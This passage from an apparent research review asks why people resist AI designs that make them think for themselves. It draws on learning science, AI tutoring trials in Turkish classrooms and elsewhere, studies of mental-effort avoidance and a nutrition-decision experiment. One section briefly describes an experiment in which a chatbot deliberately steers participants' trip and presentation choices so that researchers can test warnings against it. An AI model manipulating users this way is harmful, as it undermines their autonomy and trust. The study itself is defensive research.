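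Acceptance could rise over time as people get used to a step, or fall as they tire of it. The finance experiment gives limited evidence on this, over just eight decisions. When confident participants had made a poor first choice, those who always received advice switched to the AI's option 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those with the selective AI went from 61% to 67%. The later gap between the groups was significant, but the decline in the first group was not (p = 0.08). So people may tire of the ordinary design, with its constant advice, rather than the selective one. They could also tire of forcing steps over weeks of use, but none of these experiments followed people beyond one session.

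### People may not know what drives their preferences

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested how far researchers can trust what people say they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, they showed 50 professionals descriptions of two emails at a time and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails differed in urgency, how hard the reply was to write, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 choices, 750 in total.

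People mostly wanted help with emails that were hard to write. The odds of choosing an email were almost 14 times higher if it took high effort rather than low effort, while urgency made no measurable difference overall. When participants later ranked the four factors by importance, they put urgency first, barely ahead of effort (the average ranks were 2.06 and 2.18). Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but the main error was that participants greatly overrated urgency.

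The researchers also compared three rules for predicting the choices. A rule based on the stated rankings was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a rule that gave all four factors equal weight and 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves. The choice-based rule did only modestly better, and it had an advantage because its weights came from the choices in the same experiment.

Lai and colleagues' evidence that people exaggerated urgency in hindsight is also less convincing than it looks. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave for individual choices and in 66% of their comments afterwards. But the later comments covered 2.8 topics on average, compared with about one for the earlier reasons. As a share of all topics mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

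Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from people's behavior instead of their stated preferences. Their participants were wrong about why they wanted help, but people can know which screen they prefer without knowing why. For designs that demand effort, the study therefore casts more doubt on users' explanations, such as a fact-checker's complaint that the advice contained too many questions, than on their ratings of how much they liked a design. The choices were also hypothetical. Participants never received a draft, so they could not find out whether they would have liked the help they chose.

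## Do learners also prefer the methods that teach them less?

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists found that learners can misjudge which methods teach them more. In several well-known experiments, students learned more from a method that felt harder but believed they had learned less from it. Learners sometimes judge correctly, though, and the experiments with AI tutors only partly fit the pattern.

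### Doing well in practice and remembering later

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call a study condition a desirable difficulty if it slows learners down or feels harder but improves later memory or skill. The idea depends on distinguishing performance, what people can do during practice, from learning, what they can still do later or on a new problem. A study condition that raises performance can leave learning unchanged or reduce it.

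Suppose two students each spend an evening on 40 Spanish words. One rereads the list, and the other covers the translations and tries to recall them:

| | Words known that evening | Words known a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads the list | 34 | 14 |
| Practices recall | 27 | 22 |

That evening, the student who rereads is doing better and has good reason to feel pleased. A test a week later would show how much she has forgotten, but not how much she would have remembered with the other method.

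In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students either reread short prose passages or practiced recalling them. Those who reread remembered more after five minutes, but those who practiced recall remembered more after two days and after a week. The students who only reread were nevertheless more confident that they would remember the passage.

Learners can also misjudge the benefit of mixing examples. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed people paintings by several artists, either one artist at a time or mixed together. Mixing made people better at recognizing new paintings by the same artists, but most thought that seeing one artist at a time had taught them at least as well.

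AI designs that ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's answer resemble recall practice, but the two have different goals. It is fine for a student to get a practice problem wrong if the attempt helps with the next one, whereas an insurance claims handler needs to get the current claim right. For the handler, a difficulty that only helps next month is a drawback today. The research on learning therefore applies most directly to people who use AI to build a skill, or who need to keep one in order to check the AI's work.

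### Students learned more in active classes and felt they learned less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of class in large introductory physics courses: those in which students took an active part, and lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. The researchers randomly assigned students to one method, gave both groups the same content and handouts, and did not try to persuade them that either method was better.

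Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students in the lectures agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class, had learned a great deal, and wished all their physics courses were taught the same way. The team repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result, with almost 150 Harvard undergraduates taking part in total.

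Of these statements, only the one about learning a great deal can be mistaken. A student may really have enjoyed the lecture more. Students underrated the active classes but did not reject them. Deslauriers and colleagues reported that students in those classes felt positive about how much they had learned, though less so than the lecture students.

The same gap appears over whole courses. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. This is an association, so other differences between the courses may explain some of the difference in ratings. The researchers attribute part of the negative reaction to how instructors run the activities.

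### Why ease can feel like learning, and effort like failure

One explanation psychologists give for this error is that people mistake ease for learning. A good lecturer makes each step sound obvious, and listeners take the clarity of the explanation for their own understanding. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students who hear a "superstar lecturer" feel they are learning but will not remember the material an hour later.

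The other account concerns effort. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving Effort as Poor Learning*, found that people who felt that a study method took more effort thought they had learned less from it, which made them less likely to choose it. On this view, students in an active physics class notice that they are struggling and conclude that the class isn't working.

Both accounts could be true, and the physics experiment can't separate them because the lectures were both smoother and less demanding. But they suggest different remedies. If ease misleads learners, they need to test themselves on material that seemed clear, so that they find the gaps in their understanding. If effort misleads them, someone can explain in advance what the effort means. In *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Deslauriers and McCarty advise teachers to tell students that their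 struggle is a sign of deep learning.

That advice is only partly right, because people also struggle when they are lost. A student who has spent ten minutes on a problem may be close to understanding it or may be missing something they needed to learn first, and the effort can feel the same either way.

AI tools could lead students to overestimate or underestimate how much they are learning. An ordinary chatbot gives a fluent explanation, which a student may mistake for their own understanding. A Socratic tutor answers with another question, and the student may conclude that the tutor is useless. Students in a physics course have time to correct such a mistake. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* notes that they can discover the value of active classes over a semester, although their learning may suffer early on. Students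 who can leave a restricted tutor for an open chatbot may do so before they discover the tutor's value.

### An open chatbot and a hint-giving one in Turkish classrooms

The best-known experiment on AI tutoring took place in a large Turkish high school in fall 2023 and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

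Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute math sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was closely related to a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

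The researchers varied only the practice period, and each class kept the same version for all four sessions. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others also had an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and was told to help with the problem on the screen. A third set of classes had a chatbot that was told to give hints but never the full solution. For each problem, teachers gave this second chatbot the correct solution, common mistakes, and advice on how to respond to them.

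In the table, each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. The survey rows compare each chatbot group with the textbook group.

| | Textbook and notes | Open chatbot | Hint-giving chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score, out of 100 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam score, out of 100 | 32 | 27 | 32 |
| How much they thought they had learned | – | No clear difference | No clear difference |
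| How well they thought they did on the exam | – | No clear difference | Better |
| Exam time they would give up for AI help | – | About 2 minutes more | Nearly 4 minutes more |

Students with the open chatbot did much better during practice but scored 17% lower on the exam than the textbook group. After adjusting for earlier grades and other differences, the loss was about five points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation. In a simpler comparison, which the researchers had planned in advance, it was 3.5 points. Both estimates are statistically significant, but "17%" makes the effect sound larger than it was. The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores.

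#### Why the open chatbot hurt

When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. Students might have done badly on the exam because they learned faulty methods from it.

The researchers tested this by matching each exam problem with its practice problem. On practice problems where the chatbot tended to use a faulty method, students with access to it scored lower, but there was no evidence of extra harm on the matching exam problems. Students who had studied the faulty method would probably have repeated it on the exam, so it is more likely that they copied the chatbot's answers without learning its methods, whether right or wrong.

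Their messages support this explanation. In the last session, 36% of students' opening messages to the open chatbot were requests for the answer, and another 26% repeated the question. The most common opening message to the hint-giving chatbot by then was the student's own attempt at an answer. Students using the hint-giving chatbot also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with it.

#### What the students believed

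After each exam, students answered a short survey about how much they had learned and how well they had done. The open chatbot group did worse than the textbook group but didn't report learning less or doing worse. They had just taken an exam without help, which gave them a chance to notice a problem, but they didn't have their scores yet and couldn't know how they would have done with only a textbook. Their answers about learning were slightly more negative than the textbook group's, so a few may have noticed something, but the difference could easily be chance.

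Students with the hint-giving chatbot rated their own exam performance higher than the textbook group did, although the two groups scored about the same. They also rated the practice session as more useful. This fits the idea that people mistake ease for learning, since these students had just solved far more practice problems than the textbook group. It doesn't fit the idea that people take effort as a sign of failure, because the chatbot that made students work through the steps did not make them feel they were learning less.

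The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help during the exam. Both chatbot groups offered more than the textbook group, and the hint-giving group offered the most. Giving up time for help is sensible for a student who wants a higher score, so the answers are weak evidence about whether students misjudged their own learning.

Students therefore overvalued AI help compared with a textbook, but there is no sign that they preferred the more harmful chatbot. The hint-giving version led to higher exam scores than the open one and received better ratings. Each student used only one version, so nobody chose between them. The ratings may also reflect accuracy, since the hint-giving chatbot had the correct solutions and the open one was wrong about half the time. Students might find a current chatbot, which makes far fewer mistakes in high school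 math, harder to give up. A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily do less harm, because students can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

The exam also came right after the practice, whereas recall practice in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment helped only after a delay. A test a week later might have shown a benefit from the hints or a larger loss from the open chatbot.

#### What later work adds

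AI tutors that withhold answers have still produced small gains at best in most evaluations. In a two-year randomized trial in 18 middle schools, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised standardized test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026, *Turning Errors into Successes*). That is about as much as Khan Academy's practice exercises do without generative AI. Human tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.32 standard deviations in a review of 36 studies.

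Rojas (2025) compared sections of a university course and found that students with structured access to AI were more positive about their learning and rated the course higher, but did not score higher on exams. As in the Turkish school, the AI was restricted, and this did not prevent students from liking it.

### Instructors preferred one chatbot and credited the other

In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), 41 university instructors and teaching staff used both an effortful chatbot and an easier one. They discussed a current problem from their own teaching with each chatbot for up to ten minutes. The Socratic version asked short questions about the problem and its causes before helping to develop a strategy, while the "narrative" version replied with long lists of suggestions. Participants worked harder with the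 Socratic version, typing a median of 160 words to it and 106 to the narrative one.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked which version they preferred. The interviewer also asked what they had learned that they would use in their next class and how they had learned it, and the researchers used the reply to decide which version each instructor credited:

| | Credited narrative | Credited Socratic | Credited both, or unclear | Total |
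|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred narrative | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| Preferred Socratic | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Preferred both, or unsure | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

More instructors preferred the narrative version, but more felt that the Socratic one had taught them something. The two answers matched for 16 of the 41 instructors (39%). About 34% would have matched by chance, so an instructor's preference was a poor guide to which version they felt they had learned from.

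The 39% figure overstates the conflict, though, because it counts everyone who was undecided on one question as a mismatch. Only 25 instructors named a single version on both questions, and 15 of them (60%) named the same one each time. Of the other ten, eight preferred the narrative version but credited the Socratic one, and two did the reverse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

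Chen and colleagues did not measure learning, so their results show a conflict between what instructors liked and what they believed had helped them. Students in the physics experiment underrated the harder method, while these eight instructors credited the harder method they used and still preferred the easier one. Correcting beliefs about learning might have changed the students' preferences, but it would not change the preference of someone who already believes the questions helped and wants a list anyway. One instructor explained, "I just want it to give me the solution", which can be a reasonable wish for a busy teacher with a class the next morning.

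The instructors' preference may also have had little to do with being asked questions. The Socratic version ran on Llama 2, an older open model that the researchers had trained further, and the narrative version ran on ChatGPT. In one published conversation, an instructor said students were confusing the greatest overall benefit in ethics with economic benefit. The Socratic chatbot suggested that the peer review process might lack structure, although the instructor hadn't mentioned peer review. Some of the instructors who chose the lists might have preferred a better Socratic chatbot.

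On a questionnaire about each version, average ratings were close for clarity, tone, validation and how well the chatbot encouraged reflection. The narrative version scored significantly higher only on how practical its suggestions were. Most instructors with at least three years' experience rated it as more practical. Chen and colleagues summarize the less experienced instructors as favoring the Socratic version, but 42% of them rated the narrative version as more practical and 24% the Socratic one. The less experienced instructors sent about seven more messages to the Socratic version than to the narrative one, while experienced instructors sent about four more.

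### Difficulties that do not help, and learners who judge correctly

Learners are sometimes right to dislike a difficult method, because a difficulty is desirable only if it leads to learning. Holding down four keys to read a chatbot's reply, for example, teaches nothing. Asher and colleagues warn that a tutor's questions can fail too, because a chatbot that misjudges what a student knows can replace one question the student can't answer with several.

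Even a sensible difficulty may not improve learning. The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey made students work through the steps, but they did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. By the Bjorks' definition, the hints removed a harm but did not create a desirable difficulty, at least on a test taken the same day.

Learners sometimes prefer the method that teaches them more. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) used the physics team's questions about learning and enjoyment in an experiment with 146 second-year medical students. Each student attended an active session one day and a lecture the other, on high blood pressure and on reading electrocardiograms. Both formats used the same slides, patient cases and multiple-choice questions. In the active sessions, teams of four to six students discussed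 each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the options.

Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test after the active sessions, and their combined ratings of learning, enjoyment and teaching were 0.56 standard deviations higher. So they preferred the method that taught them more, the opposite of the result at Harvard.

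The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The medical students had already done team-based learning in their first year. Their active sessions also required only short bursts of work, always followed by an explanation, so the effort may not have felt like failure. The physics students were comparing active classes with lectures by instructors chosen for their high ratings, who would have been harder to beat on enjoyment.

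The medical students' ratings may not reflect good judgment, though. Students with below-average grades gained nearly half a standard deviation from the active sessions, while those with above-average grades gained almost nothing (0.05, not significant). But the stronger students still rated the active sessions 0.48 standard deviations higher, and the weaker students' ratings did not rise significantly more. If the ratings had tracked learning, the stronger students should have rated the two formats about the same. They may have enjoyed talking to their classmates.

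In a smaller comparison, *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) tested two versions of a workshop. In one, students took part in a computer-based experiment and analyzed their own class's data. In the other, they only heard about the experiment and analyzed ready-made data. The 39 students who filled in the questionnaire reported more knowledge and confidence after the active version, but they were no more satisfied with it. Students may therefore know that a class worked without having liked it any better.

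An AI tutor has also improved both learning and learners' experience. In an experiment by Asher and colleagues, 400 adults practiced setting up equations. Those with a Socratic AI tutor scored higher afterwards and found the session less frustrating than those who received written explanations.

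## Is dislike of mental effort the reason?

The usual explanation for why people reject AI designs that preserve human judgment is that they dislike mental effort. Experiments partly support this. When nothing else is at stake, people tend to choose the easier of two mental tasks, and they follow fewer wrong AI suggestions when the suggestions are easy to check or correct answers pay more. But researchers have rarely separated mental effort from the other drawbacks of a step that forces people to think, such as the time it takes, and people also choose to think hard when nobody asks them to.

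On this account, people feel mental effort as strain and weigh it, often without noticing, against what they expect to gain. A forcing function adds effort because users have to form a view instead of reading one. If they can't see a gain that makes up for it, they rate the design badly, look for a way around it, or go back to a tool that takes less effort. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, holds a strong version of this view. He told Communications of the ACM that people who use AI for everyday purposes typically abandon systems that require thought, however much the thinking improves their decisions. The article gives no data for this.

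### People lean toward the easier task

Psychologists established long ago that when two physical tasks bring the same reward, animals and people tend to choose the one that takes less effort. Many assumed the same was true of thinking, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no earlier work that had tested this directly.

Their method, the demand selection task, lets people choose repeatedly between two options that require different amounts of mental work. In the first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number, and participants said whether blue numbers were less than five and whether purple numbers were even. In one deck, the color usually stayed the same from card to card, so people could keep applying the same rule. In the other, it changed 90% of the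 time. Nobody told the participants about this difference, but they chose the deck with fewer changes 68% of the time.

The researchers checked several simpler explanations. Participants expected to work for an hour whichever deck they chose, so choosing the easier one would not let them finish sooner. Fourteen participants made more mistakes on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time, so they weren't just avoiding errors. Twelve said they had never noticed that one deck changed rules more often, yet they chose the easier deck 71% of the time, which makes it unlikely that people were trying to please the researchers.

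Four more experiments gave similar results with other tasks:

| Experiment | What made one option harder | Easier option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (43 people) | Frequent changes between two number rules | 68% |
| 2 (24 people) | Frequent changes between two letter rules | 64% |
| 3 (groups of 12 and 25) | Number rules, with new symbols for the options in each round | 67% and 61% |
| 4 (16 people) | Subtraction that required carrying a digit | 73% |
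| 5 (19 people) | Number rules, as in experiment 3 | 67% |

A later study of about 800 people, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, found almost the same share, 65%. The preference is therefore reliable but moderate. Even with nothing to gain from the harder option, people chose it between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. They may mind effort more when it is obvious, as it usually is in a forcing step. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* reports some evidence that people who notice the difference between the options avoid the harder one more.

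The evidence is less clear on who avoids effort most. In the fifth experiment, people who slowed down more when they had to change rules chose the easier option more often (a correlation of 0.54), as expected if the same task takes them more effort. But in the larger study, people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (0.21), although they presumably found it less taxing.

### Weighing effort against the gain

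Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed the theory of the expected value of control in 2013 to explain how people decide how hard to think. "Control" here means mental control, such as directing attention and holding back habitual responses, and has nothing to do with authority over a decision. In a simplified form:

expected value = (chance of success × value of success) − cost of effort

Both the chance of success and the cost depend on how hard the person thinks. According to the theory, people choose the kind and amount of thinking with the highest expected value. The full version adds up all possible outcomes, not just success.

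Suppose the insurance claims handler can accept the AI's suggestion, which is right 75% of the time, or read the file first and be right 85% of the time. Reading the file costs 2 points of effort, and accepting the suggestion costs nothing:

| | Accept the suggestion | Read the file first |
|---|---|---|
| A correct decision is worth 10 points | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| A correct decision is worth 40 points | 30 | 32 |
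| Worth 10 points, but reading costs only 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

In the first row, the handler does better by accepting. A screen that makes them read the file leaves them a point worse off by their own reckoning, so they have reason to dislike it. When the stakes are higher or checking is easier, they do better by reading the file.

The handler decides based on the gain they expect, which may be smaller than the real one. Someone who believes that the AI is right 84% of the time sees almost no benefit in reading the file. Learners can also underestimate the gain because they take the effort they feel as a sign that they are learning little, a tendency that *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation* describes from a meta-analysis. Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, describes evidence that people try harder as a task gets harder, but only while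 success is possible and worth the effort. A Socratic question therefore only adds effort for a fact-checker who lacks the key fact.

Kool and colleagues tested whether a reward can offset the dislike of mental effort. Participants played a game that they won by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Sometimes the number of pieces suddenly jumped, making the opposite goal quicker to reach, but changing goals meant reversing the rule for which key to press. Unpaid players were willing to finish later to avoid this mental work. After a jump, they pursued the slower goal 43% of the time, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no rule to reverse.

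Players who earned money for each completed game chose the slower goal 32% of the time after a jump and 30% at the start, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the formula, except that one cent per game worked as well as ten. The researchers suggest that one cent may have been enough to remove the reluctance.

Researchers still don't know why people dislike mental effort, and Otto et al. (2026) find no consensus among the theories. One possibility is that concentrating on one thing means giving up others. If so, a handler with forty claims waiting would dislike a forcing step more than a handler with an empty queue, even if both had to do the same thinking.

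### Does hard thinking feel bad?

Choices don't show how people feel while they think, so *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at feelings directly. It combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people in about 28 countries, including surgeons, fighter pilots and students. After each task, participants had filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. One question asks how hard they had to work, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

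People rated tasks that took more effort as more unpleasant. For each extra point of effort on a 100-point scale, the unpleasantness rating was 0.85 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues tested whether 15 characteristics of the tasks and people changed this link, including education, feedback and how much freedom the task allowed. Only the continent made a difference, with a weaker but still clear link in studies from Asia. The tasks were not very unpleasant overall, with an average rating of 34.6.

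This result doesn't establish that effort causes the unpleasantness, because the researchers compared tasks that already differed in many ways. A badly designed screen, for example, makes people work harder and also annoys them. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for ten characteristics of the tasks and samples, but bad design was not one of the ten. The figure of 0.85 is based on group averages, so it may not apply to individuals. Because few of the studies paid people for performance, participants in harder tasks may have resented doing more work for the same money.

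Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone can be absorbed in an easy puzzle or barely think about a hopeless one. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people started on their own, which theories of intrinsic motivation predict feels better the more of it people do. This second objection matters less for judgment-preserving designs, because a forcing step at work resembles the assigned tasks in the meta-analysis more than it resembles thinking people choose to do.

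The article in Communications of the ACM summarizes the meta-analysis as showing that people prefer to avoid mental effort, then discusses forcing functions. But the meta-analysis measured feelings, which David and colleagues stress can differ from choices, since people may choose a demanding activity and still find the effort unpleasant throughout.

The distinction between mental effort and discomfort could affect whether people return to a tool. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, an experiment with a hard memory task, people rated both while they worked. Changes in the two ratings were moderately correlated (0.46), but over the session effort ratings tended to fall and discomfort ratings to rise. Discomfort predicted how willing people were to do the task again, but effort did not. A company that measures only how hard its staff have to think may therefore miss what makes them avoid a tool.

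### People check more when checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test of the effort account with AI advice. The researchers ran five studies with 731 online participants, and they argue that explanations often fail because checking one takes about as much work as doing the task. To answer a question about a text, for example, a person has to read the text, and reading the AI's explanation may take just as much effort.

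Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy alone in pilot tests. Some participants also got an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

| Study | What varied | Result |
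|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze | Explanations reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones |
| 2 and 3 | How easily people could check the explanation | The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance |
| 4 | Payment for a correct answer | Overreliance fell as the payment rose |
| 5 | The value people put on explanations, in money | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand |

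In study 1, participants without an explanation relied more on wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, which they could solve at a glance. In a large maze, following a highlighted line takes far less work than searching for the exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to help with medium mazes too, but they didn't, so the effort saved may have to be large before it changes what people do. In the studies of how easy explanations were to check, one kind of explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace on the maze themselves.

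These results are hard to explain if people trust whatever the AI suggests. They also show that people can catch more AI errors without a forcing function if checking takes less effort. But insurance claims rarely contain mistakes as obvious as a line through a wall, so explanations may save less effort at work than they did here.

The studies are weaker evidence about why people dislike forcing functions. None of the five used one, and only study 5 measured what people wanted rather than what they did with the AI's suggestions. Larger mazes and written directions also take more time, so the results could be explained by people saving either time or effort.

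### Other reasons to dislike a forcing step

Some effortful designs don't seem to feel more effortful, including the forcing designs in the 2021 nutrition experiment and Ghosh and colleagues' questions about an AI's assumptions. If people dislike designs like these, the reason is probably something other than effort. Five other explanations are plausible:

| Possible reason | What it predicts | How to separate it from effort |
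|---|---|---|
| Lost time | People mind a 20-second wait as much as 20 seconds of thinking | Vary the length of a step and its mental demand independently |
| Confusion | Dislike fades once people know how the step works | Let people practice until they use the step without mistakes, then ask for ratings |
| Interruption | A question annoys people less between tasks than during one | Ask the same question at both points |
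| Resentment at being controlled | People accept a step they chose and dislike the same step when someone imposes it | Give everyone the step they prefer, but tell half of them that the software assigned it |
| Doubt about the tool | People mind less if they know that the AI has an answer | Give everyone the same step, and tell half of them that an answer is ready |

If effort were the only reason, none of these changes would matter as long as people did the same amount of thinking.

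A wish to save time can't fully explain the results of the demand selection experiments, in which the easier option didn't shorten the session and players of the board game accepted finishing later. But those participants had set aside the time and had nothing else to do. Employees may mind losing time much more.

Confusion explains the 2021 ratings slightly better than effort does, because participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but not more difficult. It is also the easiest explanation to test, since researchers only need to run a longer experiment.

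Evidence suggests that the timing of an interruption affects whether people pay attention to it. *AI Watchdog* cites a brain-imaging study in which people ignored security warnings much less often when the warnings appeared at moments that interfered less with their main task. But people can ignore a warning without disliking it.

Their own experiment, with 150 people, includes a comparison that could separate the effects of interruption and effort. A chatbot tried to steer participants toward particular choices as they planned a trip and prepared a work presentation. Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of these recommendations. With a warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Both warnings interrupted people at the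 same point, so if people found the one requiring a reply more annoying, the interruption alone could not explain it.

*Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* offers evidence for resentment. In this research, people felt worse the more effort a task required, but better the more effort they chose to give. The researchers suggest that people see effort as a cost mainly when they lack control over it. However, the good feelings may have come first, since people may put more effort into tasks they already enjoy.

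A chatbot that replies with a question can also look as if it doesn't know the answer. To test this explanation, researchers would have to tell people only that an answer exists. If they also said that the questions improve decisions, people would expect a larger gain, and the effort account predicts better ratings in that case too.

This overlap is a general problem because the formula can include any cost, such as time, irritation or wounded pride, so almost any dislike can be made to fit it afterwards. Kool and colleagues answer a similar criticism by noting that their theory could be proved wrong, because it predicts that people will avoid mental effort even when the other costs and benefits are equal. The matching test for a forcing function is whether people dislike a step that requires more thought than the ordinary version but takes no more time, comes at the same moment and is just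 as familiar. None of the AI experiments described so far keeps all three equal.

In a 2021 study, the participants who liked the forcing designs significantly less were those with a high need for cognition. Dislike of mental effort does not easily explain this, because people who enjoy thinking should mind a forcing step less. These participants may already have been checking the AI's suggestions, so the step only delayed them.

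### Why people sometimes choose hard thinking

People avoid effort, but they also seek it out and value what comes from it. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola named this the "effort paradox" in a 2018 review. Millions of people play chess, for example, even though it takes mental effort.

Some apparent effort-seeking has other causes. In the first two demand selection experiments, 6 of the 67 participants mostly chose the harder option. When the researchers changed the appearance and position of the options every round, none of 37 participants showed such a strong preference, so the earlier six probably liked a particular color or side of the screen. In other experiments, though, some people do seem to want a challenge. According to *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, participants were mostly indifferent between two fairly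 similar levels of demand, and some preferred the harder one. Small increases in effort may therefore not bother people much.

David and colleagues think that people enjoy chess because the pleasure of winning or improving outweighs the strain, which remains unpleasant. People with a high need for cognition may value those rewards more, or get them more often because they are good at such tasks. Grund and colleagues expect thinking itself to feel good when people choose it. The two views are hard to test against each other because a player who reports enjoying a hard game may be feeling less strain or more reward.

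Either way, people seem to seek or value effort under fairly specific conditions:

- They chose it. This is where effort goes with good feelings in the research on required and freely given effort.
- Success is within reach, and they can tell when they have achieved it. A chess player knows who won.
- Effort has paid off before. In one animal experiment, rats that had to run an alley five times for food later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run it once. There were only five rats in each group, but studies with people also suggest that rewarding effort makes them more willing to exert it.
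- They made the result themselves. People tend to value things more when they have worked for them, and shoppers do so with furniture they have assembled, which is why psychologists call this the IKEA effect.

The last condition may explain why Chen and Gero's participants found the question-only chatbot more frustrating than the ordinary one but felt that the writing was much more their own. A claims handler's forcing step meets almost none of these conditions. The handler didn't choose it, seldom learns whether it prevented a mistake, and ends up with nothing that feels like their own work.

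## Who accepts effortful AI aids, and who benefits from them?

People who enjoy hard thinking don't always welcome AI designs that demand it. In the 2021 nutrition experiment, they liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, even though they improved at least as much as everyone else. Both acceptance and benefit can vary with personality, experience and the stage of a project.

### Need for cognition in the 2021 experiment

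Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median of a four-item questionnaire, which left roughly a hundred people in each half. The table shows what each half did on the plates where the AI was wrong about the ingredient:

| AI wrong about the ingredient | High scorers, explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decision correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
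| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Both high and low scorers found the right ingredient significantly more often with the forcing designs, but only high scorers improved significantly on the full decision. Overreliance on the ingredient also fell significantly only among high scorers. It fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, which was about a quarter in each group. The drop in points was larger for high scorers mainly because they overrelied more to begin with.

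With the explanation designs, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking (high scorers) followed its choice on 77% of plates, and people who don't (low scorers) followed it on 50%. Low scorers were right just as rarely, but they more often picked some other wrong ingredient, perhaps because they paid less attention to the suggestion or knew less about food. Forcing people to think again did not reduce those other mistakes. People who think again can only draw on what they already know, and low scorers found the right ingredient on 44% of all plates, compared with 67% for high scorers.

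High scorers liked forcing less than explanations, with average ratings of 3.44 and 3.75, and their trust was also lower with forcing, at 3.56 compared with 3.89. Low scorers' liking did not differ significantly (3.86 with forcing and 3.73 with explanations), and their trust was 3.93 with both. The small gap in liking across the whole sample therefore comes mainly from the high-scoring half.

High scorers followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions, so they probably didn't dislike the forcing steps because they were already checking its work. They also didn't rate the task as significantly harder with forcing. Catching more of the AI's mistakes might have lowered their trust in it, but low scorers caught almost as many and trusted it as much as before. People who enjoy thinking may also want the evidence early, and all three forcing designs made them wait or ask for it, but the experiment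 can't test that explanation.

High scorers apparently found the forcing designs more complex too, but the two averages printed for this group are probably a copying mistake. They are identical to the averages for the whole sample and don't fit the group average given in the text.

### Do other studies repeat the pattern?

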